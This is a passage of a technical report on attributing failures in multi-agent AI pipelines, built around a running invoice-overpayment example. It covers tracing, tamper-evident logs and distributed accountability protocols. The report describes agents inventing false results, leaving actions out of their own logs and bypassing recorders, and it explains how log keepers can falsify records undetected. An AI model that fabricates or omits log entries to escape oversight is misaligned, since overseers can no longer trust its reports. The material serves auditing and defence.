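2. Each unit of work done for that request, called a span, gets its own identifier and a start and end time.
3. When one program calls another, it passes the identifiers along, and the new span stores the caller's identifier as its parent.
4. A central service collects the spans and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

Google put the recording code in a few shared libraries, so most programmers did not have to do anything. Of thousands of applications, only 40 in C++ and 33 in Java needed manual work to pass on the identifiers.

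Two choices that suited Dapper's purpose make it unsuitable for finding the origin of an overpayment. To protect private information, it stored the name of each call but not the data sent. It also kept only a sample of requests, because Google found that one in thousands was enough for many uses. A slow service delays many requests, so a sample will reveal it. But at a rate of one in 1,000, there is a 99.9% chance that no trace of a particular overpayment exists. Even if one did, it would show only that the reader, tool, checker and payer ran in order and that every call succeeded.

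OpenTelemetry's conventions extend spans to language models, defining operations such as calling a model, running a tool and invoking an agent. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. But in the April 2026 version, the only fields required for every model call are the type of operation and the provider. Input messages, output messages and system instructions are optional, and the documentation warns that they may contain sensitive information. An operator who accepts the defaults may therefore get a tree of spans that does not include the figure 12,500.

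The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by August 21. Operators who adopt them should record which version they used, because field names may still change.

### Which information did a decision use?

Even a trace that includes every message doesn't show which information influenced a decision. Parent identifiers show only which step started which, and timestamps show only which came first. If the checker's prompt contains both the invoice and the purchase order, the trace looks the same whether or not the checker compared them.

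*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) closes part of this gap by combining traces with PROV's links between data and activities. It adds nodes for AI agents, their tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses, and connects them to ordinary data and computations in the same graph. A programmer adds a one-line marker to a tool and wraps the model in a recording function, and the software then captures inputs and outputs automatically.

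They demonstrated it on a workflow modelled on a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics simulation explores possible settings for the next one, and a program scores them. An agent running GPT-4o then chooses a setting. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can affect thousands of later layers.

Souza and colleagues show five queries that the graph can answer. The most useful one for failure attribution starts from a faulty decision. It searches backward through the model's response, the simulation and the sensor data for the cause, then forward for the results that the fault affected. In the invoice example, the operator also has to correct any other payments or reports that relied on the 12,500 figure, and the forward search would find them.

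The demonstration shows that the queries work on such a workflow, but it did not measure how often they lead an investigator to the right origin. Someone must also recognise a decision as faulty before the search can start, and the backward search returns everything that fed into that decision, whether or not it was faulty.

Wang and colleagues explain why better logging can't supply the rest. They sort the links in a provenance graph by how someone came to know them:

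- The software records an instrumented link as it happens, such as "the payment used 13,750 dollars".
- A person or model infers a link afterwards, such as "the approval depended on the purchase order".
- An agent declares a link itself, such as "the overpayment came from the currency tool".

Declared links are the weakest evidence. A claim that one thing depended on another is nearly always inferred, because it is about what would have happened otherwise. Establishing that dependence requires replaying the run, testing it with the information removed, or using software that tracks how information flows through it. Finer logs don't help, so Wang and colleagues advise operators to keep logging at the level of steps and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on clear rules for human labelling.

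Complete input records can rule out a document's influence on a step, because a step can't depend on a document it never received, either directly or through another step's summary. The records can't prove that a document the step did receive influenced it.

### Where to capture the record

A record is more convincing if the party it concerns did not write it. A typical pipeline can keep records in four places. The agent can keep its own notes. The software that runs the agent, often called its harness, can log the prompts it assembles and the tool calls it carries out. A gateway, a program that all tool calls must pass through, can log each request and response. The server that runs a tool can log the requests it receives and the changes it makes.

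| Point of capture | False claims it can expose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Only those that contradict the agent's other statements | Anything the agent omits or invents |
| Harness | "I never received the purchase order"; "the tool returned an error" | What happened inside the tool |
| Gateway | "I called the tool"; "I sent 1,250 euros" | The agent's prompt, and calls that bypass the gateway |
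| Tool's server | "The payment went through"; "I never asked for that transfer" | Why the agent made the request |

Suppose the reader claims that it sent the converter 1,250 euros. The correct answer would then be 1,375 dollars, and the converter's answer of 13,750 would be a serious error. A graph built from the reader's account would therefore wrongly attribute the failure to the converter. The harness log would show that the reader sent 12,500, but the operator might not be able to rely on that log if the firm that supplies the reader also runs the harness and has an interest in the outcome. The operator would then want the gateway's record or the tool's.

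The tool's server also has an owner, who may prefer to blame the reader. In Dapper, the calling program and the called program both record each call. If a pipeline does the same, its operator has two records of each request. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

Some false claims are about an action's effects rather than the messages exchanged. An agent may receive the response "accepted" and report a completed payment, although the bank later rejected the transfer. The harness and gateway logs would both match the agent's report, and only the bank's records would show that no money moved.

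### Shared accounts, subagents and company boundaries

Good records at every point can still fail to identify who acted. If the checker and the payer log in to the bank under one shared account, the bank can prove that the account sent the money but not which agent used it. Giving each agent its own credentials solves this. Each credential should also identify the person or company the agent acts for, so that an agent using an employee's permissions doesn't appear in the log as the employee.

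Subagents, which an agent creates for part of a task, are harder to trace because they may exist for only a few seconds. If the reader splits a long invoice among three copies of itself, all three have the same name and version. The log needs a separate identifier for each copy, the instructions it received, and a link to the step that created it, or one copy's mistake will look like the reader's own.

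When agents belong to different companies, the obstacle to recording is a lack of authority rather than a lack of technology. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can impose its own recording rules. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can control the whole system alone. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority.

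When an operator has to decide what to record depends on the setting. Within one company, engineers can add missing fields to their logs after the first puzzling failure. With an outside supplier, the contract should specify in advance which fields both sides keep, for how long, and who may inspect them after a dispute. In an open environment, the operator may have only its own record of what it sent and received.

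PROV can join records from several organisations. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The blogger traces the chart's history through records from the newspaper, the firm that made the chart and the government agency that provided the data. Each organisation labels its own items with a distinct prefix. PROV can also record who supplied a description, so an operator can mark part of a graph as a vendor's own account.

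### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

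As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. Operators can check the amended text for the current dates.

An invoice pipeline would probably not count as high-risk. Even where Article 12 applies, it leaves most of a log's contents unspecified and lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. A system could keep its logs for six months and still lack the exact inputs an investigator needs.

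Recent international guidance for agents is more specific. Under it, developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs and set up alerts, and whoever runs the orchestrator should keep the records consistent across agents and companies. This covers most of the fields a good step record needs. But according to Wang and colleagues, no log can directly capture the influence of retrieved information. A developer who tries to comply by having the agent explain its decisions will collect declarations, which may be wrong.

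### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

Full traces can contain customers' details, passwords, confidential documents and anything else an agent has read. They also create a new target for thieves, since a log may gather in one place data that the company otherwise keeps in separate systems. Wang and colleagues recommend limiting what traces contain, who can read them and how long they are kept, and disclosing only the relevant parts. They also point out that the details a company removes for privacy may be the ones an auditor needs. For example, redacting every amount in the invoice trace would protect the supplier but also hide the misreading.

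Storage costs depend heavily on how the software saves inputs. In many pipelines, each step rereads the whole conversation so far. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens (short pieces of text), saving a full copy of every input takes

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 tokens.

Failed runs in *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, saving the full input at every step of such a run would take about 2.2 million tokens. Saving each message only once would take about 66,000, plus a list of the messages each step received. The software must then also record every cut or edit it makes to a message, or the operator won't be able to reconstruct the exact input.

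Recording only a sample of runs also saves space, but the operator can't know in advance which runs will fail. It is better to keep records of every run for a fixed period, and to keep those of disputed runs longer. The period should be at least as long as errors usually take to surface. An overpayment, for example, may go unnoticed until someone reconciles the accounts.

Trade secrets are harder to accommodate, because a vendor's prompts, tool definitions and intermediate steps may be what its customers pay for, and protocols such as A2A are designed to hide them. An operator can often locate a fault without them. If an outside firm runs the reader agent, the buyer has the invoice it sent and the figure of 12,500 that came back. These two records are enough to show that the error arose on the vendor's side. Only the vendor needs the prompt and the intermediate steps, to find out why its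 agent misread the invoice.

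## What does a tamper-evident log prove?

Records can settle a dispute only if nobody has changed them since the run. In the invoice example, suppose the firm that supplies the reader agent also keeps the log. When the overpayment is discovered, the firm changes the reader's output in the log from 12,500 euros to 1,250. The log now shows a correct reading followed by a conversion ten times too high, so the currency tool appears to have caused the error.

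A tamper-evident log can't prevent edits, but it lets others detect them. Its mathematical checks work the same way whatever the entries contain, so a log can pass every check and still be incomplete or false.

### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, a small change to the data gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

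In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so its own hash depends on everything earlier in the log:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1).

A toy version with a simpler hash than SHA-256 shows how this exposes the firm's edit. Each entry's hash is the remainder after dividing (31 × previous hash + amount) by 997, and the first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

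| Entry | Amount | Original hash | Hash if entry 1 says 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reader's output | 12,500 | 536 | 253 |
| 2. Tool's output | 13,750 | 456 | 656 |
| 3. Payment | 13,750 | 967 | 188 |

If the firm changes only the amount, entry 1 gives a hash of 253, while entry 2 still contains 536. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice the mismatch. The firm could remove it by recalculating the whole chain. But because the last hash depends on all three entries, it would then be 188 instead of 967, and a buyer who had noted the 967 beforehand would know that something had changed.

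The toy hash is too weak for real use. An amount of 13,497 also gives 536, so the firm could substitute it unnoticed. With SHA-256, the firm would have no practical way to find a substitute with the same hash.

If the firm claims that the buyer invented the 967, the buyer can disprove it with the firm's digital signature. The firm computes this signature from the hash and a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. By signing the latest hash, the firm commits itself to every entry so far. It can still sign 188 later, but the buyer would then hold the firm's signatures on two incompatible versions of the same log.

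### When the log keeper may be dishonest

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a machine that works honestly until an attacker takes it over and tries to rewrite its history. Their scheme, which they first described in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, adds a changing key to the hash chain:

1. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere.
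2. For each entry, it extends the hash chain and uses the key to compute a check value from the latest hash.
3. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and deletes the old key.

An attacker who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, the attacker cannot recover the earlier keys or forge check values for earlier entries. The attacker can delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion at the next contact. The attacker can write anything in the log from entry 501 onwards.

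This method works against an intruder but not against a dishonest log keeper, who could keep a copy of the first key. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) therefore assumes that the keeper might cheat from the beginning. In their design, outside auditors regularly challenge the keeper to prove that a given entry is still in the log and that today's log still contains everything in an earlier version.

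With a hash chain, such proofs are long because the auditor has to work through the entries in between. Crosby and Wallach used a Merkle tree instead. Suppose the invoice log has four entries: reading, conversion, check and payment. The keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the reading and conversion hashes together, and does the same with the check and payment hashes. Hashing those two results together gives a single value, called the root.

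To prove that the conversion is in the log, the keeper supplies the conversion entry, the hash of the reading, and the combined hash of the check and payment. The auditor hashes the conversion entry, combines that hash with the other two in turn, and compares the result with the root. This proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, which total 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB.

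The auditor sees only the hashes of the other entries, so a vendor could prove what its agent returned for one invoice without revealing its other customers' invoices.

This all depends on somebody outside the keeper's control holding an earlier root. If the keeper knows that nobody will check a root, it can rewrite the entries behind it and calculate a new one. Crosby and Wallach therefore have everyone who submits an entry immediately pass the signed root they receive to the auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. This happens before the keeper can persuade submitters to help with a rewrite.

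Certificate Transparency made this kind of checking public for the security certificates that vouch for websites' identities. A certificate issued to the wrong party lets an impostor pose as the site. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system requires certificates to appear in public, append-only logs, where anyone can check that a certificate is present and that a log's later roots agree with its earlier ones. Companies can't publish their agents' conversations in the same way, but they can publish the hashes. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes an agent log based on the newer version of Certificate Transparency. The operator signs the statements in the log, so an agent cannot forge its own record without the operator's key.

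### Three designs for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines these parts for agents that call tools. Each entry covers the proposed action, any policy check or human approval, what ran, and what changed. The recorder chains the entries, groups them into batches, and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then links the batches:

R(*t*) = H(root of batch *t*, R(*t* − 1)).

The recorder publishes each R, but not the entries, on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it.

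The developers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and counted how often each version of the system detected the change:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Substitute another consistent version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

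The hash chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. The last row matters most when the log keeper is a party to the dispute, since the keeper can recalculate every hash it controls. These percentages confirm that the design works as intended, but they come from ten positions in an artificial log and do not estimate how often it would catch real tampering.

The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes per event instead of 272. Preparing the blockchain transaction for each batch of 100 events took about 30 milliseconds, but a live system could do this in the background. Both delays are negligible compared with a typical call to a language model.

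*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format rather than a complete system. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and revised it on August 19. It is an individual submission, so the IETF has not adopted it. Each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous one, and signatures are optional. A closing record contains a hash of the whole session and should also give the number of records.

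The revision adds rules about when an agent's software must write a record. The software has to record refusals before execution, because a refusal logged only after the fact is poor evidence that a policy check blocked anything. The revision also says an independent component should write the records, except at the two lowest of its five trust levels. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter anything, but that is too optimistic if the agent's vendor also runs the component.

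The format can also make failures harder to attribute. To protect privacy, it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and stores only their hashes. An investigator who has the original invoice can use the hash to confirm that the reader received that file, but can't recover the amount from the hash if everyone has deleted the invoice.

Xing and colleagues designed Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT) for conversations between a user and a language model. A user can edit an old question, regenerate an answer or delete a conversation, so these conversations don't form a simple sequence. In VCT, each question and its answer form one entry, and each version of a conversation forms a hash chain. A Merkle tree combines the ends of these chains into a root for the conversation, and another tree combines the conversation roots into a root for the account. If the user deletes a conversation,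 VCT replaces its root with a hash of the old root and the time of deletion, so a record of the deletion remains.

The user and the service both sign the account root. If the buyer and the reader's vendor did this for every invoice, neither could later change the input file or the output figure without the other's signature. In Xing and colleagues' prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 KB of text.

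### What a blockchain adds

The outside party that holds the latest hash can be an auditor, a public log, a blockchain or a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time it arrived. *Agent Flight Recorder* argues that with a blockchain, unlike the others, the disputing parties don't need to have agreed in advance on whom to trust. Two companies whose agents met on an open network may have no common auditor, but both can read the same blockchain. The published hashes also survive if the company that recorded them goes out of business.

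The parties must still agree on which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and somebody must keep the entries, because a hash is useless without the original data. Recording an entry on the blockchain also doesn't show that it is true. The developers did not build the alternatives for comparison, and they accept that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already chosen an auditor.

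For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the developers estimate that publishing the hashes costs $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more but give an attacker less time to change events undetected. At one event per second, an attacker has up to 100 seconds to rewrite a batch of 100 before the recorder publishes its hash, and about 17 minutes with a batch of 1,000.

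Companies that already work together have a simpler option. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record one another's latest hashes in their own logs. If the buyer, the reader's vendor and the bank did this every hour, the vendor could not rewrite last week's entries without contradicting the other two logs.

### An intact log can be incomplete or false

A hash chain starts from whatever the log keeper writes. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove what follows from this for an auditor who wants to confirm that an agent obeyed a rule. In their example, a firm says that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The auditor can find that the records support the claim, that they contradict it, or that they leave it undecided. The argument runs as follows:

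1. Imagine two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log.
2. The log is identical in both versions, including every hash and signature.
3. An auditor who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't.
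4. The auditor can therefore only answer "undecided".

Giving a witness the latest hash doesn't help, because the witness would receive the same hash in both versions. The auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that would show any unapproved email, such as the log of a mail gateway that every message must pass through.

It takes less evidence to refute the claim than to support it. If the gateway shows that the agent sent even one email, and a complete record of approvals contains none for it, the claim is false, even if other records are missing. But Zhao and colleagues also give a case in which the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have bypassed the log, but this evidence alone doesn't justify blaming it, because the log may have lost an entry or a person may have used the same account.

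Zhao and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. The false return numbers in AgentDecept showed that agents do invent them, and a hash chain preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones.

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues that tested both kinds of falsehood. Aider, a program for running coding agents, keeps a log of its own runs. Dai's team added a hash chain to this log, then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs. The researchers found all 28 falsehoods by comparing aider's log with a second log kept outside aider.

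The hash chain was bound to score zero, since aider computed the hashes after deciding what to write. The experiment demonstrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The unmodified programs are more informative about that. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent, another program for running coding agents, left tool calls that the model had requested out of its log. It rejected certain replies, such as those with several calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone, and the logs looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

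A sealed log still restricts a dishonest keeper, because the keeper has to falsify an entry before sealing it. If the reader's vendor must lodge each hash within a minute, it can't wait for the buyer's complaint and then change 12,500 to 1,250. It would have to record the false figure during the run, when it probably didn't know that the reader had made a mistake. Anchoring hashes promptly therefore protects well against a cover-up of an honest error. It does little against a vendor that expects trouble and writes a misleading log from the start, or against a bug like SWE-agent's.

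### Receipts, sequence numbers and independent recorders

Sequence numbers can reveal some missing entries. If a log contains requests 1, 2 and 4, an auditor will ask about request 3. But a keeper that assigns the numbers itself can leave out an event before numbering it, without creating a gap. The numbers are more useful when the other party assigns them, because a buyer that numbers its invoices can check that the vendor's log contains every one. The buyer also needs to know the last number, since a log that stops at 3 looks complete even if there was a fourth request. A count in the closing record, as in Sharif's format, helps only if the keeper writes it honestly.

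A receipt is a signed statement from the other party to an exchange. If the vendor signs each answer together with a hash of the invoice it received, the buyer can later prove that the vendor answered 12,500 for this invoice, even if the vendor deletes its own log entry.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another proposal to the IETF, extends this idea to chains of agents. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through the user's agent, a booking agency's and an airline's, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Under the proposal, the user's side records the request, each agent records its actions and whom it delegated to, and each outside service records what it received. A shared identifier links the records, and an independent public log issues receipts for the important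 ones. The user could then see where in the chain the request for a cheap flight became a business-class booking. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude.

An independent recorder covers events for which the other party gives no receipt. Dai and colleagues' outside log captured all traffic between the agent's software and the model, along with every program the software started and every file it changed. They compared this log with the agent's own. Events missing from the agent's log were omissions, and events found only in the agent's log were inventions or alterations. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting the logs, then made one alteration in each of 66 logs. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

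The recorder has to sit where the action takes effect. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or either record of its messages, so the messages in the outside log were also false. Only the outside log's record of running programs exposed the change, because it had stored the failure code the test returned. The agent must also be unable to bypass the recorder. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked every network connection except the one through the recorder.

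That level of control is realistic inside one company's test environment but harder to achieve across several firms. An operator can begin with the most important actions that somebody else already records. The bank keeps its own list of payments, so the company in the invoice example could compare that list with its agents' log every day. This would reveal any payments missing from the log and any logged payments that the bank never made.

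## How do distributed systems prove that a participant misbehaved?

A tamper-evident log shows whether somebody changed a record, but not which of two companies is lying when their logs disagree. Computer scientists have worked on that problem for decades in distributed systems, where computers, called nodes, cooperate by exchanging messages. Some of their methods can prove misbehaviour to an outsider who trusts neither side.

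### Liars who tell different stories

Lamport, Shostak and Pease described the basic difficulty in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent. The traitors stand for broken or dishonest components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. Engineers now call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault.

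With three generals and unsigned messages, a single traitor makes the problem unsolvable. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, because the messages he sees are the same in both cases. An operator faces the same puzzle if the reader sent the payer a figure of 1,250 euros, but the checker reports receiving 12,500 from the reader.

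An army needs at least 3*m* + 1 generals to cope with *m* traitors. With a commander and three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes the commander's order to the other two and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander sends three different orders, all three lieutenants end up with the same set of orders and make the same decision, because they follow the same rule.

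This procedure tolerates a traitor without identifying the traitor. A lieutenant who receives "attack" twice and "retreat" once can't tell whether a colleague altered the order or the commander sent that colleague a different one.

Signatures can provide the missing proof. If the commander signs every order and the lieutenants show each other what they received, two conflicting signed orders prove that the commander is a traitor. The problem then has a solution for any number of traitors. But a signed order can still be wrong. If the reader signs 12,500 and sends it to everyone, the other agents will all agree on the wrong figure.

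### How PeerReview collects proof

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built a general system for proving faults, which they describe in *PeerReview*. It is for nodes that belong to different organisations. Each node has a signing key tied to its identity, so its owner can't escape blame by giving it a new name. Several other nodes act as its witnesses. The system works as follows:

1. Each node keeps a hash-chained log of its inputs and outputs. With every message it sends, it includes a signed commitment to the log entry for that message, and therefore to everything earlier in the log.
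2. The receiving node logs the message with the sender's commitment and returns an acknowledgement containing a commitment of its own. Each side then has proof that the other logged the message. A node can't invent an incoming message, because it would need the sender's signature.
3. Nodes forward the commitments they receive to the witnesses of the node that signed them. The witnesses request the log entries between the oldest and newest commitments, and check that all the commitments fit one unbroken chain.
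4. The witnesses replay the log. They start a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the node's software, from a saved state. They then give it the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones.
5. If a node doesn't acknowledge a message or answer a request, its witnesses forward the message or request and suspect the node until it responds.
6. Other nodes fetch the evidence from the witnesses and check it for themselves.

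In one of the researchers' examples, a server has 10 units of storage to lend. It grants 5 units to one client and then 8 to another, although the first client has not returned any. Each client sees a normal grant. Replaying the server's log exposes the violation because the reference implementation would not have made the second grant. If the server keeps a separate log for each client, each log looks correct on its own, but the commitments the clients hold don't fit a single chain.

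### Suspected and exposed nodes

A node is exposed when another node has proof of its misbehaviour, and suspected when it has left a message or request unanswered. Exposure is permanent, whereas a suspicion ends when the node responds. If a correct node is one that follows the protocol, PeerReview guarantees the following:

- Every correct node eventually suspects, and never stops suspecting, a node that never acknowledges a correct node's message.
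- If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects the culprit or a faulty accomplice. An accomplice is a node that sent messages resulting from the violation.
- No correct node permanently suspects another correct node.
- No correct node ever exposes another correct node.

The detection guarantees assume that, for every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct. If a dishonest node's witnesses are all dishonest too, it may escape detection, but the system still won't expose a correct node as faulty.

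All the guarantees assume that a node's software responds to the same inputs in the same way, that resent messages eventually arrive, and that nobody can forge a correct node's signature. They also set no deadline for detection, so in the invoice example, proof may arrive long after the overpayment. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that accountability alone is not enough when a fault does irreversible harm, as when a cash machine pays out money.

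The researchers measured the costs in several applications:

| Measure | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time of a file server to an empty request | 78 microseconds | 1,624 microseconds |
| File server capacity, two witnesses per server | Full | About one-third |
| Traffic per node in an email system, five witnesses per node | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |

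Signatures caused most of the delay. Capacity fell because each server also had to replay the work of two others, though servers could handle short bursts at almost full speed by postponing the audits. To replay an agent's work, each witness would have to run the agent's language model again, so two witnesses would roughly triple the computation.

The number of witnesses each node needs also limits the size of the system. If up to 10% of 10,000 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 1,000 witnesses to guarantee that at least one is correct. If the witnesses are chosen randomly and the operators accept a one-in-a-million chance that some node has only faulty witnesses, 10 per node are enough, because 10,000 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.000001.

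### A dispute over a missing message

Suppose the buyer in the invoice example notices the wrong amount and says it sent the payment firm a cancellation. The firm paid anyway and denies receiving one.

The buyer can refute the firm's denial if it has the firm's signed acknowledgement, which commits the firm to a log entry containing the cancellation. If the firm produces a log without that entry, the log's hashes won't match the hash it signed, which proves that it tampered with the log. If the firm refuses to produce the log, it remains under suspicion.

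Without an acknowledgement, the buyer's log shows only that the buyer recorded a cancellation. The buyer may never have sent it, the network may have lost it or the reply, or the firm may have ignored it. Under PeerReview, the buyer gives the signed cancellation to the firm's witnesses, who forward it to the firm. An honest firm ends the suspicion by resending its earlier acknowledgement or, if it never received the message, by accepting it now.

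If the firm stays silent, the witnesses can't prove misconduct, because a slow or broken connection looks the same to them. Other nodes may still refuse to deal with a node they suspect. In a video-streaming test with 100 clients, Haeberlen and colleagues had one client forward data only when its witnesses challenged it. That client still received most of the video on time, but it had to send more data than if it had cooperated.

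A late acknowledgement clears the firm of suspicion but doesn't settle the dispute, because it proves that the firm has the cancellation now, not that the buyer sent it before the payment. Commitments the buyer gave other parties at the time might show that it had logged the cancellation by then, but not that it had sent the message. A contract between the two companies should therefore specify that a cancellation takes effect only when the buyer receives an acknowledgement.

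### Catching equivocation

Equivocation means giving conflicting accounts to different parties, as the treacherous commander does. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) studied it in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, which describes how to store shared files on a server its users don't trust.

In a simplified version of SUNDR, users sign the complete history of operations each time they read or change a file. The server can't forge a change, but it can hide one. Suppose Alice changes a file and the server shows Bob the history without her change. Bob reads the old file and signs that shorter history with his read added. Alice and Bob have now signed two different histories, and neither continues the other.

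From then on, the server has to hide Alice's later operations from Bob, and Bob's from Alice. If it shows either of them a later operation by the other, the signed histories will conflict and the user's software will detect the deception. This property is called fork consistency. A server can still deceive users who never compare what they have seen, for example if Alice goes offline after her change and Bob doesn't know that she was ever online.

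Li and colleagues suggest limiting how long a deception can last by having a trusted device update one file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that the server can't have separated them more than five seconds ago.

SUNDR alerts honest users to a fork, but the fork may not convince an outsider that the server is to blame. The users sign the histories, so two of them could deliberately sign incompatible ones to discredit the server. In PeerReview, whoever keeps a log also signs it. If a vendor signs one log for the buyer and another for the bank, with different versions of entry 7, the two signatures prove that the vendor equivocated. An outsider can check this without knowing which version is true or rerunning any software.

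### Replaying unmodified and randomised programs

Programmers have to build PeerReview into each application, which is impractical for software they can't modify. In *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010), Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues instead run the whole program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The software that manages the virtual machine keeps a log of all messages and of events whose timing could affect the program, such as clock signals. An auditor can then replay the log on a reference copy.

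The auditor doesn't have to trust the software that writes this log. If the machine's owner changes the record of messages, it won't match the signed commitments that other parties hold. If the owner leaves the record intact but runs altered software, the reference copy won't reproduce the recorded messages.

The researchers tested this on Counterstrike, an online game in which players run the program on their own computers and some modify it to cheat. The audits detected all 26 cheats the researchers had downloaded from the internet, without any information about how they worked. The game's frame rate fell by 13%, and each player's log grew by about 148 MB per hour. Auditors can save time by checking only parts of a log, but they may then miss a fault that permanently changed the program's state.

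Programs that make random choices create a different problem, because an honest node and its reference copy may choose differently. A node could log the seed its software uses to generate random numbers, but anyone who sees the seed can predict the node's future choices, and a dishonest owner could pick a seed that produces the choices they want.

Backes, Druschel and colleagues solved both problems in *CSAR* (2009). The parties choose the seed jointly, by a procedure none of them can control. The node then uses it to calculate a sequence in which anyone can check past values, but only the node can calculate the next one.

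A toy version starts from the seed 2 and continues 18, 17, 8. Dividing the cube of each new value by 55 leaves the previous value as the remainder. Anyone can check the 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2. Finding 18 from 2 is easy only because 55 is small. With a number hundreds of digits long in place of 55, this step is practical only for the node, which knows the number's secret factors. The node hashes the values in the sequence to produce its random numbers.

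Generating a random number this way took less than 20 microseconds, and checking one took less than 10. A dishonest node can still predict its own future numbers, but it can't change them without being detected.

This matters for language models, which generate text partly at random. Suppose a vendor's agent recommends suppliers, and the vendor wants it to favour an affiliate. If the vendor controls the random numbers, it can rerun the model until the agent recommends the affiliate, then log only that run. An auditor who replayed the run would get the same recommendation and find nothing wrong. CSAR would require the vendor to use the next random number in the sequence. This might prevent the manipulation if an auditor can replay the model exactly, although Backes and colleagues did not design or test the method for language models.

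### A judge that is fair and complete

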